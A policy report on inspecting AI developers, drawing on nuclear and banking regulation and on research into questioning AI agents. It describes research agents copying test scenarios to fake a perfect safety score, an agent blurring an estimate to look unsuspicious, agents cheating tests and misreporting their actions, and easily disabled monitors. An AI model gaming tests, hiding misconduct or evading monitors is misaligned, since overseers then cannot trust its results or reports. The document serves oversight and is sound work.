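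To find out why the first test gave a perfect score, the experts repeat the training from the checkpoint saved before the change, this time without the 50 test scenarios. This takes only a few hours because the change was small. The retrained model gives a false account in four of the 50 scenarios, the same number the original model would average. The perfect score probably came from the leaked scenarios rather than the change itself.

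The experts also restart the research agents' model 300 times from moments shortly before the copying, with simulated tools. The model adds the test scenarios to the training data in 96 of the reruns, or 32%. When the experts add an explicit rule against this, which the developer's instructions had lacked, the number falls to nine, or 3%. The regulator now has grounds to recheck every other safety finding from agents that ran on the same checkpoint without such a rule.

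## Entering premises and interviewing staff

The regulator in the invented case now knows that the safety claim is false and that leaked test scenarios probably produced the perfect score. To find out whether anyone at the company suspected this before publishing the claim, or whether the same fault affects experiments still running, it would have to question people and watch the work as it happens. Nuclear and financial regulators have long had legal powers to do both.

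### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the US. Under 10 CFR 50.70, reproduced by FindLaw, anyone who holds a plant licence must open its records, premises, activities and nuclear material to inspection. This duty comes with the licence, so inspectors don't need to suspect an offence or wait for an accident.

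The operator of a US nuclear reactor must give Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear them, so a worker can raise a concern on site without colleagues listening. The suggested size is 250 square feet for a single reactor. The operator pays for heating, light and cleaning, and the NRC supplies the furniture and communication equipment.

NRC inspectors get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have shown identification and followed the usual rules on security, radiation and personal safety. Under NRC guidance, if an operator requires reasonable training for its own new staff, or an escort while they learn their way around, it can require the same of an inspector.

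The operator must also make sure that its employees and contractors do not warn anyone that an inspector has arrived. The NRC has cited plants because workers tipped off their colleagues, according to an NRC blog post that Kearney (2017) republished. In the post, Paul Cataldo, the senior resident inspector at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, says he can trust what he sees because he can go to any document, machine or person without asking permission or giving notice.

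An operator that refuses entry breaks the terms of its licence. The NRC can fine it more than $300,000 a day for each violation and can suspend or revoke the licence, which would shut the plant. When a critic objected that such entry was an unreasonable search, the NRC replied that licence holders had consented to inspection in advance. An AI developer without a licence has not given that consent.

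### Examiners inside the largest banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps examiners permanently in the offices of the largest ones. Federal law (12 U.S.C. 481) lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. The OCC must conduct a full on-site examination of each large bank at least once a year, and can examine them more often. Examiners read loan files, risk models, internal audits and board papers, and they sit in on meetings. The OCC can issue orders against a bank that resists and fine it. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

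Even a large permanent team can miss a disaster. In 2012 traders in JPMorgan's chief investment office lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives while the OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate subcommittee concluded the following year that the bank had left important information out of what it gave the OCC, and that the examiners had not followed up warning signs in reports they already had, such as repeated breaches of risk limits. An AI regulator could easily fail to follow up warning signs too, because it would receive much more material.

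### Short-notice access under the Additional Protocol

IAEA inspectors mostly visit places where a country has declared nuclear material. Under the Additional Protocol, which a country can choose to add to its basic inspection agreement, they can also visit any building at a nuclear site to check for undeclared material or activities. To visit other locations, they usually need a question to resolve, such as an inconsistency between the country's declaration and a satellite image.

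The agency must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice and state its reasons. If inspectors are already at a site for another inspection, the notice for a further building there can be two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. Inspectors may look around, measure radiation, take environmental samples and, at some locations, examine production records. The country can ask for "managed access", such as having a commercially secret machine covered, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

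Refusing access carries a lighter direct penalty than it does under the American regimes. The IAEA cannot fine anyone, although its board can find a country in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. When Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, inspectors lost the access they had under it.

A national AI law could impose fines for a refusal, but the regulator would still lack the evidence. The law would be more effective if it also barred developers from relying on any safety finding that inspectors had been unable to check. Notice periods would also need to be much shorter than the two hours that may be enough for nuclear inspections, because deleting a folder takes far less time than removing all traces of plutonium from a building.

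### Defining the site

Research by an AI agent can be spread across several places, whereas a nuclear plant occupies one enclosed site. The agent might run on rented chips in one state, take instructions from a researcher working at home in another, and store its code with a separate company. Inspectors who entered the developer's headquarters might find only laptops and meeting rooms. In the data centre, they would see rows of machines but could not tell by looking at them what experiment was running.

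The law could instead define the site by what happens there. The site would then include every system that runs the developer's agents, stores their records, or lets staff start or monitor them, regardless of who owns it. Each part of this has a precedent. The NRC's rule covers a licensee's activities and records as well as its premises, and the Additional Protocol's definition of a site includes neighbouring buildings that provide essential services to a nuclear facility. Under the US Bank Service Company Act, when a bank pays another company for certain services, the regulator can examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises.

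Under a similar rule for AI, inspectors could go directly to a cloud supplier to learn which accounts rented which chips, for how long, and how much data left the machines. The supplier may not be able to read the data if the developer holds the encryption keys, so inspectors would need access to both companies. They would also need the consent of foreign governments to inspect data centres abroad.

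Physical visits to a data centre would still have some uses. Inspectors could check that the number of machines matches the compute records, or that the machines used for a dangerous test have no connection to the internet.

Inspectors should not need to enter the homes of remote staff. The developer controls its employees' work accounts and usually their laptops, so it can hand over what is on them. Video calls are good enough for routine questions, but sworn testimony is safer to take in person, because an interviewer on a call cannot tell who else is listening or whether someone is sending the witness answers.

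### What inspectors would be able to see

The rights of a resident inspector at a nuclear plant translate fairly directly:

| At a nuclear plant | At an AI developer |
|---|---|
| A private office on the site | A private room with company computers, and the regulator's own phones and network |
| Access equal to that of regular employees | A read-only account on the systems for code, experiments, agent logs, monitoring and staff messages |
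| Freedom to watch any activity | A live view of any running agent's transcript, including its raw chain of thought |
| No warning to workers that an inspector is present | No warning to staff or agents that an inspector is watching |
| Inspection of contractors' work on the site | Access to the cloud supplier's account, job and network records |

A read-only account would let inspectors search and open records but not start, instruct or stop an agent. OpenAI already gives some access of this type to the four groups it has appointed as assessors. Depending on the assessment, they can receive checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and information from monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. However, none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, as Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety research group Nightingale complained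 in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This omission is serious for an investigator because staff often raise doubts with each other long before anyone puts them in a report. Inspectors' accounts should include such messages, with exceptions for legal advice and personal matters such as health.

Watching agents live would let inspectors test the developer's logs. They could pick 300 running agents at random, note what each is doing, and demand the transcripts a week later. If the developer's systems lose or alter 1% of transcripts, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 will be affected. The developer could not prepare for this check, since it would not know which agents the inspectors had picked.

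Inspectors should not rely only on the developer's alerts to decide which agents to watch. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR's researcher inside Anthropic found several fairly simple ways to disable the company's monitor, and called this weakness "a reliable, easy to implement single point of failure".

Live observation is a poor way to catch a particular act of misconduct. The agents in the invented case worked for six days. If inspectors visited on 12 randomly chosen days a year, the chance that at least one visit fell within those six days would be about 18%. With 50 visits it would be about 59%. Inspectors would also have to be watching the right agent among thousands. Live observation is mainly useful for showing inspectors how the research is really done and making staff less willing to cut corners.

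Unannounced sessions work only if the ban on warnings also covers the agents, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. An agent that could read the company's login records might notice an inspector's account. The developer should keep those records on a system the agents cannot reach and not mention inspections in the agents' instructions.

Inspectors can limit the disruption that developers may object to. A read-only account interrupts nobody, and inspectors can run large searches on a copy of the logs to avoid slowing the main system. Interviews take more staff time, but 30 two-hour interviews would take only 60 hours, plus preparation. Stopping a large training run would be much more disruptive, because it could leave thousands of expensive chips idle. Only senior officials should be able to order this, under a separate procedure that lets the developer respond.

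### Permanent presence or remote supervision

Nuclear inspectors need to be at the plant because they look at pumps, valves and control rooms. Bank supervisors mostly read and talk to people, which they can do from anywhere. The OCC still keeps staff at the largest banks, though British regulators generally do not. AI research is more like banking than nuclear power, since inspectors could read most logs from their own office over a secure connection.

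An inspectors' office at the developer's site would still let staff approach an inspector informally, as workers do at nuclear plants, and let inspectors examine the most sensitive material without removing it from the building.

A permanent team is expensive. If five AI developers each had 15 inspectors, as many as the Federal Reserve's smaller teams at the biggest banks, the 75 inspectors would cost $22.5 million a year, assuming $300,000 each including overheads. That is more than twice the $10 million a year allocated to the US government's centre for testing AI, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Financial regulators usually cover such costs by charging the firms they supervise, and each AI developer's share, $4.5 million a year, would be a minor expense for a leading one.

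The NRC is meanwhile reducing its inspections. In March 2026 it voted for changes that, together with others, cut standard inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, which cites 25 years of safe operation under the current system. The NRC also dropped five of its resident inspectors' procedures, which had found few problems, and moved the most important parts into other procedures, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). When an inspection rarely finds anything, it may be unnecessary, or the inspectors may be looking in the wrong place. The NRC has decades of data to help it tell the difference, but an AI regulator would have none at first, so it should start with more inspection than it expects to need and cut back once it knows which checks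 find problems.

Inspectors who spend years in a company's offices may come to share its point of view. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned Carmen Segarra to examine Goldman Sachs and dismissed her in 2012. She claimed that she was dismissed because she refused to change a critical finding about the firm, which the New York Fed denied.

Commercial ties can compromise voluntary evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A levy set by law avoids this problem because the developer cannot reduce it in response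 to a harsh report.

Politicians can also capture a regulator. The Associated Press reports that officials at the US testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear this could lead the centre to alter or mute its findings. Others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. A statute could reduce the risk by requiring the regulator to keep each inspector's original findings and record who changed them and why.

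On balance, the best arrangement would probably be a small team dedicated to each developer, with an office on the developer's premises for sensitive work and interviews. The team would do its routine reading remotely and hold live sessions at random times. Its members would rotate, and a second team from the regulator's headquarters would recheck a sample of their conclusions. This would have some of the advantages of a permanent presence, but inspectors wouldn't spend every working day among the people they inspect.

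### Preventing leaks

Developers would worry that inspectors might leak their research methods or give attackers a route to their models. On 31 August 2026, METR, which holds secrets from several developers, disclosed two security incidents that show how this could happen.

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running agents on a personal rented server behind a Google login. A flaw in the application, which AI had largely written, silently switched off the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked an agent there for its access key. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of computing credits. METR failed to notice partly because its own evaluations use so many tokens that heavy traffic seemed normal. It was also not paying for the credits, so there was no natural limit on spending. The researcher had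 no access to sensitive data, and the key worked only for public models.

In early May, attackers started probing METR's systems more methodically. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing their passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left open a way to query the database behind its public transcript viewer. That database should have contained nothing sensitive, but it included some outputs from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had also probed this entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or obtained any non-public data.

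METR divides its information into four levels of sensitivity and restricts access to the top two. This limited the damage in March, because the attacker reached only a researcher without sensitive access. It helped less in May, because the sensitive data was in the wrong place. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. A government regulator could also put sensitive data in the wrong place, and it would be a much bigger target because it would hold the secrets of every leading developer.

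The regulator can avoid most of this risk by examining material on the developer's premises and leaving it there. Inspectors would read logs and test checkpoints on company machines, and take away only their notes, the digital fingerprints of the files, and any extracts they need as evidence. The law can also punish officials who reveal secrets. When operators raised this concern, the NRC pointed out that the law requires federal employees to keep proprietary information confidential, and that it reviews inspection reports for such information before releasing them.

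When inspectors work on site, the company can see what they open on its machines. If managers learn that an inspector is reading every change to one scoring program, they can work out what the regulator suspects and prepare their answers. The law could let only a few security staff see the record of inspectors' activity and forbid them to share it with managers or researchers unless they suspect a breach. The regulator would still have to trust the company to obey, so inspectors might also open some irrelevant files to disguise what interests them.

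### Compelling people to answer

Once the SEC has authorised a formal investigation, its staff can use section 21 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 to subpoena a witness and take testimony under oath. The witness can bring a lawyer, and a reporter records every word. Lying is perjury, which carries up to five years in prison. If the witness does not appear, the SEC can ask a federal court to order them to, and a witness who defies the order can be punished for contempt. Witnesses can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, but the SEC can then ask a court in a civil case to draw an unfavourable conclusion from their silence.

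British law can compel people to answer an investigator's questions, but it limits how their answers can be used. Under section 171 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, an investigator appointed by a financial regulator can require a person under investigation, or someone connected with them such as an employee, to attend an interview and answer any question the investigator reasonably considers relevant. If the person refuses without a reasonable excuse, a court can treat the refusal as contempt.

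In exchange, section 174 stops a compelled answer from being used as evidence against the speaker in most criminal trials, or when the regulator seeks to penalise them for market abuse. It does not protect a speaker who lies in the interview, and it stops applying if the speaker brings up the answer themselves. The regulator can still use the answer against the speaker's employer.

The British approach would probably suit AI investigations better, because the regulator's most urgent need is usually to find out what happened. Researchers who made an honest mistake have less reason to fear the interview, and those who did something worse cannot stay silent. The disadvantage is that prosecutors need other evidence to convict anyone, though in AI research they may well have it because the logs record so much.

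Investigators must be able to choose whom they interview, because an employee who thinks a safety finding is wrong may well not be on a list drawn up by the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will select the employees they can speak with. Boise State Public Radio reports that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that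 the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Staff may also fear for their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The three allege that the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI denies the allegations and says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive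 information.

The public evidence does not show who is right, but an employee who reads both accounts might reasonably decide to tell outsiders as little as possible. A compelled interview gives staff better protection, because the law requires them to answer and the company cannot treat the answer as a leak. The law should also make it an offence to punish a witness or to demand to know what they said.

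A company lawyer's presence can inhibit a witness, especially if the lawyer also represents the witness. NRC's *10 CFR 19* allows an official to exclude a lawyer who represents several interests from an interview under subpoena if there is concrete evidence that the lawyer's presence would obstruct the investigation. The test should be this strict because a witness who faces penalties for a false answer needs proper advice. An AI regulator could reduce the need for exclusion by having the company pay for a separate lawyer of the employee's choice.

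### What only people know

Agent logs record the agents' instructions, but often not the reasons for them. A researcher who asks agents to reduce deception may want to understand the problem, or may need a better score before a release date. Interviewers should ask who set the goal, what would have happened if the agents had failed, and whether anyone discussed which answer they hoped for.

Inspectors also need to find out who really approved the result. The records may show that a researcher clicked "approve", even though the decision to publish came from a manager who never opened the file. Staff may also have known about problems that were never logged, such as a test the whole team considered too easy.

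A regulator should ask staff early on which records exist, while those records can still be preserved. It cannot demand a private message channel, a paper notebook or an old copy of the logs without knowing that it exists. The engineers who built a system usually know where its records are, including the ones missing from the company's official list.

Interviewers will generally learn more if they ask for a witness's own account before showing the witness any logs. Otherwise the witness may fit the story to the documents. Interviewing people separately and soon after one another also gives them less opportunity to agree on an explanation.

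### A named person for each agent project

Requiring staff to answer an investigator's questions is of little use if they don't know the answers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its staff learned that Claude models had broken into three organisations only by reviewing transcripts of past tests. If an investigator had interviewed the people in charge of those tests before the review, they would presumably have honestly denied that anything had gone wrong.

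This problem may be common. Secure AI Now reports that METR found agents inside AI companies often had permissions comparable to those of employees, and that METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of what the agents did. One agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a task, then made its estimate less precise to avoid looking suspicious. Someone who read only the estimate would have had no reason to question it.

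British financial regulation offers a remedy. After the 2008 financial crisis, investigators often found that no individual seemed to be responsible for a bank's failures. Under the Senior Managers regime, which began in 2016, each senior manager of a bank needs the regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in an area a manager is responsible for, the regulator can penalise the manager, but it has to prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

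Regulators have already applied the regime to a failure of technology. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The Bank of England's supervisory arm later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the bank properly supervised the supplier that built and ran the system. Like a researcher whose agents do the work, he did not write the faulty software himself, but it was his job to check that it was ready.

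Rules could require an AI developer to name a responsible person before any agent project begins. That person would record the goal, the models and tools, any data the agents must not touch, and where the logs will be kept. Each agent would carry a project label, and any agents it started would carry the same one, so that every run could be traced to a person. Before anyone used the result in a safety claim, the responsible person would have to state what they had checked. An investigator would then know whom to interview first, and a responsible person who said they did not know what the agents had done would be admitting that they had not done their job.

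This could make scapegoats of junior researchers, who cannot control 60 experiments on a platform that someone else built. Dividing the responsibility would be fairer. The named researcher would have a duty to understand the project and explain it, and a senior manager would answer for whether the company's systems made that possible, for example by limiting how many agents one person could supervise. The British test of reasonable steps would protect both from penalties for faults they could not have prevented.

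Signatures can also become a formality. In the invented case, the researcher approved a result after opening only its summary, and she might have signed a longer statement just as readily. The regulator can compare what people say they checked with the record of what they opened, but it could not do this with a general promise from executives. For example, a legislative framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal released in October 2026 would have AI executives certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Executives would need to base these certificates on reliable statements from each project.

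### Entry and interviews in the invented case

The regulator's inspectors arrive unannounced at the developer's office and use read-only accounts to look at all 40 safety experiments that agents are running that day. In nine of them, the agents can open the test scenarios that the developer will later use to judge their work, and storage records show that agents in two of the nine have already done so. The developer removes the access that afternoon, before publishing results from any of the nine experiments.

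The inspectors then interview the researcher under a law like the British one. She explains that her manager wanted the rate of false accounts to fall before a planned release. She wrote the instructions herself and did not forbid the agents from using the test scenarios, because she assumed the platform hid them. She confirms that she read only the two-page summary and adds that she was supervising 11 other agent projects that week.

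When the inspectors ask who would know how the platform controls access, she names an engineer the company had not mentioned. He tells them that he noticed the fault two months before the experiment and posted a warning in a message channel for platform staff. The regulator had not demanded the channel's records because it did not know the channel existed. The messages show that the head of the platform team read the warning and postponed the repair.

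The developer therefore published its safety claim while one of its managers knew of a fault that could invalidate it, although the researcher who approved the claim probably did not know. The regulator can use the interviews as evidence against the company, but it could not use the researcher's answers to prosecute her unless she had lied. If the company had named responsible people, the engineer would have known whom to warn, because the register would have listed everyone whose project depended on the platform.

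None of the witnesses could explain why the agent copied the test scenarios and called this routine preparation. The researcher first read that part of the transcript when the inspectors showed it to her.

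## Questioning the research agents

The regulator could ask the agent why it copied the test scenarios, because the developer has preserved the transcript and the checkpoint the agent ran on. Financial and nuclear law offer no precedent for this. A trading program leaves records, but inspectors cannot ask it for its reasons. An AI agent will answer almost any question, and investigators can put the same question to hundreds of identical copies, but it is hard to know whether the answers are true.

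### Three ways to ask

In a resumed run, investigators load the original checkpoint, restore the agent's full context from a chosen moment, and add their question as the next message. The context is the text the model works from, including its instructions, earlier reasoning and tool outputs. It is the model's only memory of the run, because the weights do not change while the model works. Given the same text, the checkpoint recalculates almost the same activations, so a resumed agent is as close to the original as anyone can get.

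Even a resumed agent can lack some of what is in the transcript. If a run becomes too long for the context window, the surrounding program usually replaces older material with a summary, and some programs also drop the reasoning from earlier turns. By the sixth day, the agent in the invented case might no longer have its reasoning for something it did on the first. Investigators should therefore resume the agent from a point shortly after the act they want to ask about.

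They also need to know how accurately they have restored the run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) lists several methods that already restart agents from saved states, but none comes with a measurement of how faithful the restoration was. Small details can affect accuracy. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored the recorded position of a random number stream, all 24 of their cases agreed with the live run.

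A fresh copy of the same checkpoint has no memory of the run. Investigators can show it the old transcript and ask why the agent copied the folder, but its answer is only an interpretation of a document. It might interpret the document better than another model would, since it shares the original's habits. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on this. One team fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour and concluded that the model had information about itself that its behaviour alone did not reveal. Another team asked models whether sentences were grammatical and found that each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

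A different model can answer only from what the record contains. Wijk and colleagues had to use one at OpenAI because the main model was unavailable. They improved GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis somewhat by changing their prompts. But a different model's answers are still interpretations of the logs, and a regulator should test them as it would any other AI's.

A company's statement that "the model explained its actions" could refer to any of these methods, so the law should require the company to specify which one it used.

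### What agents disclose about misconduct

Agents that cheat usually have the information they would need to admit it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studied 467 episodes in which programming agents had cheated on tasks where a test contradicted the written specification. In 454 (97%), two judges agreed that the agent's reasoning recognised the conflict. In about a third, the agent described its approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in about a third, with some overlap, it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. What the agents then told the user varied widely between models, so a regulator cannot assume that one developer's agents are as candid as another's.

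Agents' own reports also leave out most of what they did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares reports with the logs and finds that the reports mentioned about one action in 11. The further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its report drifted back towards that plan. An investigator would learn more by asking about particular files and decisions than by asking for a general account.

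An agent's account of its actions can change depending on how it is questioned. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that installed software without permission and tried to obtain wider access to the system. The agent first reported a technical failure caused by a missing component, but in a structured debriefing it described the episode as a possible breach of policy. The study recommends structured questioning for this reason. However, one incident cannot show which account was closer to the truth, and the questions may have suggested the second one.

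Models are poor judges of their general habits too. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about how they behave on everyday tasks. In 96.4% of answers, the models said they explicitly admit an error when they correct it, but they did so in only 22.9% of actual cases. This looks like a bias towards flattering answers, although the models underrated themselves on one point. They said 60.7% of the time that they make no visible check after feedback, but this was true only 36.6% of the time. Asking an agent whether it usually respects test data would therefore be of little use.

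### Training models to confess

Developers can train models to be more forthcoming. In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described a version of GPT-5 that writes a separate "confession" after its answer, listing any instructions it broke. During training, the reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and a confession of cheating did not reduce the reward for the answer, so the model had no direct incentive to hide its misconduct. Across tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases.

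Two other teams published related results shortly before. Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on examples of honest self-reports, which raised their average honesty rate from 27% to 52% in five settings that differed from the training. Chloe Li and colleagues taught models to admit simple factual errors, and found that the models then also admitted to hidden objectives when questioned. But Li's team had written those objectives into the models' instructions, so the models only had to repeat information already in their context.

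None of these experiments involved a model that had developed its own reasons to deceive its developer. Such a model could falsify its confession too, particularly if training had taught it which kinds of misconduct the grader missed. A confession can also be wrong because the model does not realise it did anything improper. The method is still promising for ordinary misconduct, but a regulator would need to know whether the research agents had been trained to confess, and how often that training led innocent agents to confess.

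### Whether models can report their own reasoning

Suppose the agent in the invented case replies that it copied the folder to check the file format. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) sets two conditions for believing such a statement: it must be accurate, and it must arise from the process it describes. If the second condition isn't met, the agent might be giving a reason that is plausible for programmers in general. In experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that were not the real causes.

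The strongest evidence that models can meet both conditions comes from experiments that alter their activations. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed a model's internal states without changing the text it could see, and the model's reports about those states changed as a result. In the earlier *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Anthropic's Claude models, which sometimes noticed it and named it correctly. Some models could also use their recalled intentions to distinguish their own words from words Lindsey had added to their responses. If this ability became reliable, a resumed agent might be able to tell investigators that someone had edited its transcript.

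In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the conclusions of such work are premature. They point out that a model in Lindsey's experiment could succeed just by noticing that something was unusual. To test this, they added a third condition in which an odd prompt, rather than a change to the model's activations, pushed it towards a concept. Four open-weight models still often reported tampering, even though their instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on Lindsey's models because outsiders could not access them.

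In another experiment they reviewed, a model had to predict labels that researchers had calculated from its own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues assigned labels at random, so that they were unrelated to the input, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label.

The September study avoids part of this criticism because the visible text stayed the same. But reporting a concept that a researcher has just inserted is much simpler than explaining a decision made partway through six days of work. All these experiments also test only whether a model can report its internal states, not whether it would do so when it had something to hide.

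### Audits of models with hidden goals

Researchers can test interviews more directly by giving a model a secret and asking someone else to discover it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as opposing AI regulation or inventing academic citations. They then had an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 question each model and make ten guesses about its secret. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model.

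Its best tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, a second model wrote many different opening passages, and the target model continued them as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the target's activations generally did worse. One that was intended to push the target towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%.

Many of the investigating agent's successes did not depend on a confession. It identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, because the concern appeared in ordinary answers, but it detected a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. A regulator would similarly learn more by giving the research agents new tasks than by asking them what kind of agents they are.

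Sheshadri and colleagues also showed how easily a developer could spoil an interview. Their models often confessed at first, so the researchers had another model remove the revealing parts of the confessions, then trained the original models on the edited versions. The models then confessed far less often. Penalising the original confessions was even more effective. A developer could produce a similar effect by accident, for example by training a model not to make embarrassing statements about itself.

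*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer method that brings out hidden behaviour by retraining a small part of the model. It worked on all seven *AuditBench* models tested, but the researchers had screened 13 and kept only those that showed the behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts meant to trigger it. An agent that cheats once in 10,000 runs would not have passed this screening, so nobody knows whether the method would expose it.

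Researchers created all these hidden behaviours. A model that acquired a goal during ordinary training, and understood why it should conceal that goal, might be harder to expose. Failing to find hidden behaviour in an audit is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

### Reading lies from activations

A probe is a small classifier that detects signs of lying in a model's activations. In principle, it would let investigators check an agent's answer without relying on what the agent says. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports the most favourable recent results. Researchers trained probes on falsehoods about material in the models' context, and the probes also detected falsehoods the models told about themselves. On politically motivated falsehoods, the probes achieved an AUROC of at least 98% (guessing would score 50%) for every model but the smallest. On two models, they worked better when the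 earlier reasoning stayed in the context, which is another reason to restore the whole run before an interview.

The classification score was poor for only one trained model, at 63%, and that model deliberately underperformed in mathematics. This weakness matters because research agents might also withhold effort.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute examined why such results vary. They instructed 31 models to lie and trained 13 others to hide something. One of these 13 believed its user was female. It used feminine grammar when translating a diary entry into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers, where guessing scores 0.50. Three detectors that used activations or word probabilities had median scores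 between 0.81 and 0.85 when models lied on instruction. The scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on models trained to lie.

A judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82. However, Cooney and colleagues had chosen models that stated their hidden beliefs in their reasoning, because they needed proof that the models were lying. This problem is hard to avoid, since researchers can confirm a lie only if they can detect it, and so their tests leave out the models that hide their lies best.

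They also corrected an influential result from 2025, in which a probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. After they fixed an error in its calibration, the probe caught 73.2% of lies. They concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, although the detectors may still be useful alongside other evidence.

A probe may also miss an agent that has convinced itself that its conduct is justified. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared two models that behaved with equal hostility. One knowingly deceived people, and a probe caught it 96% of the time. The other produced justifications for its hostility that showed no internal conflict, and the probe mostly missed it. If the agent in the invented case really regarded the copying as routine preparation, its explanation might pass a perfect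 lie detector without justifying the experiment.

A detector developed for one kind of lie may also fail on another. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that standard methods often do, especially if the transcript alone does not reveal the lie. A regulator using a probe would have to test it on the same checkpoint and on the type of misconduct it suspected.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose that, before any interview, investigators think there is a 10% chance that an agent used forbidden data. Guilty agents admit it 60% of the time, and innocent ones wrongly admit it 5% of the time. If the agent makes an admission, the chance that it is guilty becomes:

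(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.105, or about 57%

If it denies the accusation, the chance becomes:

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.895, or about 4%

An admission justifies a search for more evidence but is far from proof. If guilty and innocent agents both admitted guilt 5% of the time, the chance of guilt would stay at 10% whatever the agent said. A lie detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 would add only a little. If it caught 65% of lies and wrongly flagged 35% of honest denials, a flagged denial would raise the chance of guilt from about 4% to about 8%.

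Careless questions can make an admission weak evidence of guilt. If a leading question made innocent agents confess 30% of the time, without changing how often guilty agents confess, an admission would raise the chance of guilt from 10% to only about 18%.

Asking many copies of the agent may not solve this, because the copies share the same weights and context and may all make the same mistake. Three admissions would raise the chance to more than 99% if the copies' answers were independent. Asking 30 copies shows how consistently the agent answers, which is useful, but it gives much weaker evidence than 30 independent witnesses would.

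Investigators can estimate the two admission rates by questioning agents whose conduct they already know from the logs. The 60% would then apply only to the kind of guilty agent that investigators can catch. An agent that hides its misconduct better would presumably admit it less often, so a denial deserves less trust than the 4% figure suggests. An admission loses value mainly if innocent agents confess too easily.

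### An interview procedure

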